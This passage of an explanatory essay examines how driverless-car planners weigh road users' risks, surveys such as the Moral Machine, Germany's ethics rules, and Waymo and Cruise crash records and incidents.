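- **Maximin** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.
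- **Responsibility** reduces the weight of risks that people bring on themselves, for instance by breaking traffic rules. The reduction is never complete, because the car would then stop caring about that person's risk.

The letters b, e and m are weights. In the cyclist example, path A has a Bayes cost of 0.65 and an equality cost of 1.1, while path B has a Bayes cost of 0.70 and an equality cost of 0.2. If only these two principles count, the planner chooses path A when b is more than 18 times e, and path B otherwise. The responsibility principle can also change which path has the lower total risk. The planner assigns some responsibility to every motor vehicle because heavy, fast vehicles bring most of the danger to the road. If it therefore counted the occupants' risk as a fifth smaller, path B would have the lower total, 1.24 compared with 1.28 for path A.

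Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Some were recordings of real traffic from the United States, Europe and China, and others were dangerous situations made by hand. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not include risk in its calculations at all. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner gave the car's occupants about the same risk as the selfish one, or slightly more, and gave other road users much less, with the largest reductions for pedestrians and cyclists.

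In the simulated accidents, however, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other road users also followed fixed courses and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle. The formulas therefore redistribute *estimated* risk as intended, but nobody has shown that fewer cyclists would be hurt.

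Of the designs discussed so far, this planner comes closest to functional morality on the high reading. It represents the expected injury to each person and counts it against a path, whereas a simpler planner might store only a minimum distance. It can do this in traffic situations that nobody listed in advance. However, it can represent few moral distinctions. The researchers concede that it cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road because somebody is chasing him. They also left the weights open and wanted society to set them, perhaps differently in different countries.

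### What has followed since 2023

TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software in traffic on its research car, EDGAR. The same year, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to later accounts by other researchers, they objected that the planner took some principles out of context, that the principles could conflict, and that the paper describing the planner did not explain well enough how to resolve the conflicts. The cyclist example supports the objection about conflict, since a weighted sum always produces an answer but does not justify the weights.

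Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, found a different fault in the Munich planner, which estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. When a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its path is already planned, but the other driver doesn't know that path and may swerve. Their own planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other people are about the car's next move. In one simulation, the car merged into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider gap when they could not.

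The researchers compared three versions in 683 simulated scenarios. The first minimised the car's own risk, the second minimised everyone else's, and the third balanced the two. Compared with the first version, the balanced one raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The second version had the highest overall risk because it put so much on the car itself. As before, the simulated traffic does not react, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because hardly any good models of it exist yet.

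The Torc planner handles conflicts between rules by sorting nine families of rules into four ranked tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. Breaking a rule in a higher tier carries a far larger penalty than breaking one in a lower tier. The ranking is not absolute, since a large enough gain in comfort or efficiency could in principle outweigh a small loss of safety. In 150 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data, the planner did about as well overall on safety and regulations as the human drivers in the recordings, but somewhat worse on a few rules, including the speed limit. Its great merit is that it logs in every cycle which rules it relaxed and by how much. An engineer could look this up after an incident, whereas most human drivers could not reliably report which rules they had relaxed.

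### When the car learns to drive from examples

A planner can also be trained instead of being given a written cost function. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. Training rewarded good driving but limited the accumulated "ethical risk", calculated from collision probability and harm as in the Munich planner. They report lower ethical risk than with the methods they compared it to. The trained network outputs a target position and speed directly, without calculating the moral formula to choose among paths. The formula can still be read in the training code.

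In end-to-end driving, a single neural network takes in camera images and produces a path or steering commands. Engineers train it largely on recordings of human drivers. Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software to this approach in 2024. Such a network may have no separate steps for classification, prediction and scoring, and no explicit weight for a cyclist's safety. How much room it gives a cyclist depends on millions of numerical parameters, none of which represents the cyclist's risk by itself. If the drivers in the recordings passed cyclists too closely, the network may learn to do the same.

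Engineers still make moral choices when they select the recordings and decide what to reward in training, but those choices are harder to examine than a formula. Researchers at a 2016 seminar noted that one can in principle prove that explicitly coded moral rules work as intended, whereas a system that learns its behaviour from data may be unable to explain why an action is right (Fisher, List and colleagues, *Engineering Moral Machines*).

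Some recent models produce explanations. LINGO-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2024, drives and comments on its driving in plain language. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, generates a short explanation of the causes of a manoeuvre before it generates the path. It might write that it is moving left to leave space for a cyclist. This looks like the kind of justification Moor wanted to use to judge robots.

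However, a network can learn to write plausible sentences about good driving that have little influence on where it steers. One way to check is to change the explanation while keeping the camera images the same. If replacing "leave space for the cyclist" with "the road is clear" doesn't change the path, the explanation wasn't affecting the steering. Another way is to remove the cyclist from the images and see whether both the sentence and the path change. Passing many such tests is some evidence that the model represents the cyclist as a reason for moving over, which is what question 2 asks, whereas the sentence alone is very little evidence.

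Researchers can also study a learned driver without examining its internal workings. *DriveCombo* (2026) is a set of questions about situations in which several traffic rules apply at once. In one, the model has to put an approaching emergency vehicle's right of way ahead of a steady flow of traffic. Such questions test what a model knows, but it may still drive differently. To study behaviour, researchers can run the scoring method of Suryana and colleagues backwards and infer which weights would have led a car to choose the path it took.

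A single choice of path rarely shows which rule a planner follows. In the cyclist example, a selfish planner and one that minimises total risk both choose path A. A tester could distinguish them by raising the cyclist's risk on path A from 1.2 units to, say, 1.6. The total risk would then be 1.7 for path A and 1.4 for path B, so the planner that minimises total risk would switch to B, while the selfish one would stay with A.

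### What companies have made public

Companies have disclosed some of the principles behind their planners, but rarely the numbers. Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, has published the most explicit rules. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) lists several: do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another. Mobileye's Shai Shalev-Shwartz told the newspaper that company simulations produced no accidents when every driver followed the rules. This is little evidence of how well the rules would work on streets where most drivers do not follow them.

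He also said that manufacturers could adjust the software to suit the vehicle, so that a sports car drives more aggressively and a minivan puts safety first. This may be good marketing, but cyclists and other people outside the car have no say in the setting. In the same article, Volvo promised that its autonomous cars would drive calmly and keep to speed limits.

For other companies, much of the evidence comes from watching the cars. Suryana and colleagues based their cyclist scenario on a video in which a Tesla running an earlier version of Full Self-Driving stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road, while a human driver ahead overtook illegally. The car obeyed the line on that occasion, but the video doesn't show whether the software had a rule against crossing, rated the manoeuvre as too dangerous, or had not recognised that it could pass.

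Waymo, Tesla and Wayve have described parts of their technology, but none has published the weights or training rewards that would show how its cars trade a cyclist's risk against a passenger's. Even Torc says that its unusually open paper does not describe any production system. The researchers at the 2016 seminar wanted driverless cars to carry an "ethical black box" that records their moral decisions for accident investigators. In a car with a planner like Torc's, the box could store the rule that the planner overrode. If the car used an end-to-end network, the box could store the camera images, the chosen path and perhaps a sentence of explanation, but investigators would have to infer the priorities.

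## Should a car be told whom to spare in an unavoidable crash?

A planner that scores paths by risk still picks one when every path ends in a collision. For years, the public debate about driverless cars was mostly about whether the car should then swerve into one person to save five, or kill its own passenger to save people on a crossing.

These cases come from the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. She was writing about abortion and wanted a case on which readers had no fixed opinions, as LaCroix (2022) explains in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. Later philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson, varied the story. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push a man onto the track to stop it, although both acts kill one person to save five. Philosophers compare such cases to find out which difference people are responding to.

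The trolley problem was easy to adapt to cars. A car with failed brakes replaced the trolley, lanes replaced the tracks, and software replaced the person at the lever. Psychologists could then ask the public what the software should do.

### Approving of a car and buying it

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked 1,928 Americans about such cases in six online surveys. In the first, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

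The third survey asked people to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as moral. But when they rated how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers, on a scale up to 100, the median was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always put its passengers first. Bonnefon and his colleagues called this a social dilemma, because people wanted others to drive the first kind of car but wanted to ride in the second kind themselves.

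A government could require every car to minimise deaths, but most participants disliked that idea too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. The regulation could therefore lead to more deaths. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 500 deaths a year, and a rule about sacrificing passengers would prevent five more a year. If the rule put off enough buyers to delay the cars by one year, it would take a century to make up for the 500 lives lost.

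These purchases were hypothetical because nobody could buy the product, and the researchers warned that opinions might change. The result also matters less where people hire a ride from a fleet, since the operator chooses the software. A nervous passenger can still choose another company, though.

Other experiments found similar attitudes. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put participants in the driver's seat in virtual reality, and most spared the greater number. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, researchers varied whose perspective participants took. Those who took the pedestrian's perspective were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least. Anyone who wants to base a rule on public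 opinion therefore has to decide which perspective people should take when they are asked.

### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then helped to run a far larger experiment, the Moral Machine, a website their team opened in June 2016. It showed visitors two pictures of the same unavoidable accident, one in which the car stayed on course and one in which it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories.

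The scenarios varied nine factors. The possible victims were people or pets, many or few, young or old, crossing legally or illegally, of high or low social status, fit or unfit, female or male, and pedestrians or passengers. The ninth factor was whether the car had to swerve to spare them. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* ranks the preferences in the order listed here, from the strongest, for people over pets, to the weakest, for staying on course.

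Several factors changed at once, so the researchers separated their effects by calculating how much each one changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. The difference between younger and older characters was 0.49. Since one of the two groups always died, the younger group survived in roughly three out of four such choices. The researchers called the preferences for sparing people, more lives and the young possible "building blocks" of machine ethics.

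They compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere. The Southern cluster had a strong preference for sparing women and, compared with the other clusters, a weaker preference for sparing people over pets. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status.

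*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reuses the results to test robots. It gives scores for four countries, on a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest.

| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
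| High status over low status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that respondents there had the weakest preference for saving more lives of any ranked country, not that they had no such preference.

Awad and his co-authors acknowledged two large limits. Their respondents were volunteers with internet access, not representative samples. The scenarios also specified with certainty who was a child or an executive and who would die, which is information no real car has.

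### What if people may choose equal treatment?

The website did not let anyone answer that a person's sex or status should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had produced some of the preferences. They made one group of British and American participants choose whom to save, and gave a second group the added option of treating both kinds of people equally. In the first group, 87.7 per cent would save women rather than men, but 97.9 per cent of the second group chose equal treatment.

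Awad and colleagues, the Moral Machine team, objected to the wording. The first two options referred to killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally, which sounds pleasant. Their reply noted that when Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Even so, 92.6 per cent wanted cars to ignore gender. Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1 per cent preferring to spare people who were obeying the law.

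The team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after their 13 decisions, one for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was equal treatment for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age. The evidence about age is weaker than it looks, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, and people often leave a slider close to where they find it. The team also looked separately at users who had moved the slider, which helps, but someone who moved it only slightly may still have been influenced by where it started.

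The two sides agree about social status. Visitors who favoured executives over homeless people when clicking on pictures rejected that preference when they could state a principle. The public seems to be divided about age, or at least to answer differently depending on the question. Later researchers have taken the criticism into account. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how groups discuss such a case with an AI teammate, included a rule that treats all lives equally.

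### Germany's answer

Germany had settled part of the question before the Moral Machine results came out. Its transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) issued 20 rules, three of which deal directly with unavoidable crashes.

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Under rule 8, genuine choices between one life and another cannot be standardised, or programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, as well as offsetting victims against one another. It continues: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." It also forbids people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people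 who do not.

The ban on offsetting victims and the permission to reduce their number seem to conflict. The commission reconciled them by arguing that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in which crash, so a policy of reducing injuries can be in everyone's interest. Compulsory vaccination is similar, since it harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But the commission allowed such programming only if it reduces the risk to every road user equally.

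That condition is hard to meet because a car that always steers away from the larger group lowers the risk more for people who usually travel in groups, such as families and school classes, than for someone who cycles to work alone. The cyclist might still be safer than she would be among human drivers, but she would not benefit equally. The commission admitted that it had not fully agreed on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save.

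The government turned part of this into law. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires autonomous vehicles to have a crash-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. The Bundestag passed the bill, and the law is dated 12 July 2021.

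Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches three cyclists. It could steer towards a single cyclist in the next lane, or towards a man on the pavement. The ban on using personal characteristics doesn't settle the choice, because the number of people in a group is not a characteristic of any of them. The commission's rule about uninvolved people protects the man on the pavement, but the bill's crash-avoidance provisions contain no such rule. A car that steers towards the single cyclist and a car that brakes as well as it can in its own lane would both seem to comply with the law, since neither uses the cyclists' personal characteristics.

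The scope of the ban is also unclear. The Munich planner's separate harm formula for people outside vehicles reflects the traffic situation, not their personal traits. If the planner also accounted for older people's bones breaking more easily, it would be using age, even if only to minimise injury. However, the ban applies only to unavoidable danger, so a car may still slow early near children because they are likely to run into the road.

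Under the German rules, a car has to distinguish people from animals and objects, but in an unavoidable crash it must ignore people's age and sex, even if its cameras can detect them. This complicates the idea that a machine becomes more moral as it detects more about people, because ethical sensitivity here includes leaving some information out of the decision.

The commission's rule on age conflicts with the Moral Machine results. Awad and his co-authors did not think governments had to follow public opinion here, but they expected a strong backlash if a car sacrificed a child. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, defended its position in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview his university published under the motto "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Even if programmers don't rank people by age, they still influence who dies,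 because any way they program the car to respond will affect the outcome.

### How often would a car face such a choice?

Himmelreich objected that trolley cases are rare and also slightly incoherent as traffic situations. The car must have too little control to avoid a collision, yet enough to select its victim. The ethicists Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids listed further differences between trolley cases and real crashes. The person at the trolley lever decides alone and at once, knowing what each choice will do, whereas many people decide about a car's software long in advance, and the car has only probabilities to act on. Philosophers also set legal responsibility aside in the trolley case, which nobody can do after a real crash.

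Uncertainty about who will be hit can reverse the choice between braking and swerving. Suppose a car is heading for two people. If it brakes in its lane, each of them has a 30 per cent chance of being hit, because the car may stop in time or they may jump clear. If it swerves, it misses them both but has a 70 per cent chance of hitting a woman who is not expecting it. The expected number of victims is 0.6 for braking and 0.7 for swerving, so braking is better even if only the number of victims matters. If the software is only 80 per cent sure that the two shapes ahead are people, the figure for braking falls to 0.48. Swerving also uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for slowing down.

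The public seems to judge such cases in much the same way. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of this debate, when outcomes were uncertain, participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not that produced the best result.

Bonnefon and his co-authors answered the point about rarity by arguing that, with millions of cars on the road, even very unlikely events will happen, and the software has to determine what the car does then. This is right, but people often take it to prove more than it does. A car can follow the rule "brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane unless another path is clear" in these situations without a list of whom to spare.

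Such a simple rule also has moral consequences, which its designers should have to defend. It favours people who are not in front of the car, and sometimes more people will die than if the car had swerved. But the problem deserves less effort because it is rare. Under the German commission's rule 5, manufacturers should prevent dilemmas from arising, through better brakes, cautious driving and restrictions on where the cars operate. Driving past a school at 30 km/h instead of 50 will probably save more children than any instruction about whom to hit.

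### Dilemmas as tests

Some researchers have used the Moral Machine as a benchmark, a set of test cases with a score for each program. LaCroix argues that this is a category mistake, because a benchmark needs correct answers, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, and moral dilemmas are designed to have no agreed answer. The score measures how closely a program agrees with the average respondent. LaCroix accepts that this may be worth knowing but denies that it shows how ethical the program is.

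The practice continues in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave language models 10,000 crash scenarios and calculated how much each of the nine factors influenced their choices. It then measured the distance between these nine numbers and those of the human respondents, counting a shorter distance as better alignment with human preferences.

Suppose the human respondents have a preference of 0.5 for saving more lives and 0.3 for saving people of high status. A model with the same preferences has a distance of zero. A second model, with a preference of 0.5 for more lives and 0 for status, has a distance of 0.3. The first model gets the better score even though it favours executives over homeless people, a preference the respondents themselves rejected on the sliders.

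LaCroix's argument does not rule out every test that uses crash scenarios. Hardly anyone thinks that a car should run over a child to save a dog, so that case effectively has a right answer, and a car that failed it would have a serious fault. Testers could keep cases like this and drop those on which thoughtful people disagree. The result would be closer to a safety test than to a measure of moral judgement.

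### Does the majority decide?

Even an accurate survey would not settle whether engineers should follow it. In "The Immoral Machine", the philosopher John Harris attacked the whole project, arguing that popular preference has no moral authority. Some results support him. The transport researcher Noah Goodall noted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that respondents preferred sparing dogs to sparing criminals. Bigman and Gray asked what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would have concluded that cars should be programmed to act on it.

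Awad and his co-authors did not claim such authority for their data. They wrote that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy, but that people will refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repellent. That gives governments a reason to explain an unpopular rule rather than drop it. In a separate paper, however, some of the team proposed a system that would make a car's ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes.

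Engineers are still attracted to the idea. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes training cars with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare possible outcomes and the software learns to produce those they prefer. It presents the inconsistency of human preferences as a feature of moral reasoning rather than a failure. But a car that learned from forced choices might learn to favor people of high status, and engineers would then have to remove that preference, which requires a standard other than the preferences themselves.

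Cultural differences make the problem harder. *The Relativistic Car* considers the implications of two views of morality. If right and wrong depend on a culture's dominant beliefs, the same crash behaviour can be right in one country and wrong in another, so a car driving from Spain, in the Western cluster, into France, in the Southern one, might have to change its priorities at the border. If morality is the same everywhere, at least one of two cultures that disagree is mistaken, and counting votes will not show which.

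### Choosing a victim in advance

Misselhorn has a different worry. She argues that if a cost function determines who gets hurt in an unavoidable collision, its designers have defined legitimate targets, much as the designers of an autonomous weapon do. Unlike a driver who swerves in panic, a company that programs the same swerve approves of the victim's death calmly and in advance, for every car it sells. This objection is part of a wider argument that machines should never decide about life and death.

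The comparison fits some designs better than others. A weapon is meant to hit its target, whereas a car's planner treats every collision as an outcome to avoid and would take a harmless path if it found one. The car also doesn't need the victim to die. If the single cyclist in the next lane escaped unhurt, the three others would still be safe. But a rule that steers the car towards someone who was in no danger does select her, and she could fairly ask who gave the manufacturer that right. A car that brakes in its lane hasn't selected anyone in this sense, although its designers knew that some people would be in the way. This argument won't convince people who reject the distinction between redirecting a danger and failing to redirect it, and more than half a century of debate about the trolley problem has not settled that dispute.

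### Could the car choose at random?

Some writers have proposed that the car should draw lots. If it cannot avoid hitting one of two strangers, a random choice gives each the same chance of being spared, and the designers do not have to rank them.

When one path would kill more people than the other, choosing at random raises the expected number of deaths. Suppose one path kills five people and the other kills one. If the car tosses a fair coin, the expected number of deaths is three, compared with one if it always spares the larger group. A weighted lottery could instead make the chance of choosing each path proportional to the number of people it saves, so the car would spare the five in five cases out of six. This would give the single person some chance of survival, but the expected number of deaths would be about 1.7.

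Misselhorn rejects lotteries for two reasons. One option may be morally better in the particular situation, even if nobody can state a general rule that explains why, and choosing by lottery disregards that. She also thinks that leaving a person's life to chance fails to respect its unique value. Defenders can answer that a lottery shows both people equal respect when there is no good reason to prefer either. That answer works for two strangers in identical danger, but not when one is on the pavement and the other has just run a red light, because many people would see a reason to spare the person on the pavement.

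A car also doesn't need to choose at random to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray suggested that a car can treat lives as equal by ignoring, or failing to detect, people's age, sex and status. It can then brake in its lane, or take the path with the lowest expected harm. Even if two paths have the same expected harm, staying in the lane has an advantage over a coin toss, because the people in front of the car can guess where it will go and try to get out of the way.

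## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Driverless cars have driven far enough for statisticians to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that carries passengers in more than ten American cities with nobody at the wheel.

### Waymo's crash figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

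| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 fewer (82%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 fewer (82%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 fewer (95%) |

Multiplying the first row's rates by 271.3 gives about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers. Seven of Waymo's injury crashes involved pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and nine involved cyclists, compared with 65. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear collisions (88 compared with 169), perhaps because even a carefully driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

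Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaving out freeways because Waymo has driven too little there for a comparison. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile.

The last step corrects for crashes that people never report. Federal researchers estimate that the police do not hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo assumes 100 crashes for every 68 in the records. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. The figures for airbags and serious injuries do not include this correction.

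The human drivers in the benchmark include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of them were in old cars. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. Swiss Re, an insurance company that worked with Waymo, made a stricter comparison, with recent car models driven by people. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those models.

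### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, studied an earlier period, from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was lower by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but Waymo had only recently started there and the sample was small.

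The institute's researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because companies also had to log incidents as trivial as a scraped undercarriage. They judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes qualified, including 64 involving Waymo cars driving with no one at the wheel. These judgements affect the result, but not enough to reverse it. If the researchers had wrongly excluded 20 of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would be about 58 per cent instead of 68.

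The study isn't completely independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and its own crash reports. Still, the study's injury figure is very close to Waymo's. In an announcement of earlier figures, Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute, who thought the consistency across cities strengthened the conclusions.

Other operators provide much less data. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. It could not calculate a crash rate for either company because neither had published its driverless mileage. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Tesla and Zoox also claim their technology is safer than human drivers. Outsiders cannot check these claims without mileage data. Federal regulators opened an investigation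 into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the vehicle launched in Austin.

Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider even Waymo's data incomplete. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long warned against judging driverless cars by their average crash rate alone. A fleet can have few crashes overall and still drive recklessly in one kind of situation.

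### Why can't we compare deaths yet?

In recent years, about 1.2 people have died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles. A count this small is weak evidence of how dangerous a fleet is, because chance can hide a large difference. Over that distance, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none about one time in six, and a fleet half as dangerous would have three or more deaths more than one time in five.

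The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and groups them with serious-injury crashes.

### The woman under the Cruise car

A low crash rate does not show whether a car responds to moral features, because a car that brakes for a child after detecting only an obstacle may crash as rarely as one that recognizes a child. Failures are more informative, because investigators can ask whether the software missed something, lacked a suitable rule, or had what it needed and still acted inconsiderately. Only the last would suggest a lack of moral understanding.

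On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Cruise described the second collision as unavoidable. The taxi stopped, then moved again to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Fortune (2024) reported that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

The engineering firm Exponent later reconstructed what the sensors had recorded. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that the woman fell out of view of the car's laser scanner, but one camera still captured her feet and lower legs. According to the article, the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person or keep track of her.

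According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the car was pulling over as a safety measure, to reach a "Minimal Risk Condition", which normally means stopping somewhere out of the way. Pulling over made things worse because the software had lost track of the woman.

A failure of perception best explains why the car dragged the woman, but the car also lacked a rule against moving after hitting a person until someone had found that person. Its sensors had detected her before the impact, and with this rule it would have stayed where it was even with every camera covered. Such a rule is ordinary safety engineering and doesn't require the car to understand why dragging someone is wrong.

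### Passing a stopped school bus

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025 the Austin school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo's cars passed such buses. In one of them, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student was still in the road.

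In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, Waymo explains that its cars had stopped, or begun to stop, for school buses as they should. The cars also had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car, in the report's words, "reasoned that it should proceed". Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped took priority over making way, installed the new version in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

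Of the failures described here, this one comes closest to a lack of moral understanding. The software was following its rule for stopped school buses until another rule, which usually produces considerate driving, overrode it. A human driver would be unlikely to make this mistake, because anyone who knows what the stop arm is for knows that the bus driver wants traffic to wait.

However, the failure can also be described as two rules in the wrong order, and Waymo tried to fix it by reordering them. The company's cars have also responded wrongly to things they had detected when there was no such conflict between courtesies. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flood and slowed down but did not stop, which is hard to describe as a failure of moral understanding.

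The fix for school buses may not have been enough. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry called a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) put the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quoted Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. The later incidents suggest that the wrong order of the two rules wasn't the only cause, but they don't prove that the update failed, since they occurred over a longer period in which schools and regulators were watching closely.

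One later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

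Here the software picked out the right feature but was unsure about it, and a person gave the wrong answer. Handing hard cases to a human is a common alternative to giving a machine moral capacities, but it works only if the human looks carefully. The car would have done better to wait until the arm folded back.

### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car hit her. This almost exactly matches the driver's problem of the parked van, with a child who might step out from behind it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the car was within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

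Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the safety board's preliminary findings, which differ slightly. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and hurried across the road between it and the car in front. The Waymo was going 17 mph when it braked. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. According to Waymo, the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it touched her. If so, it hit her with about an eighth of the energy it had before braking.

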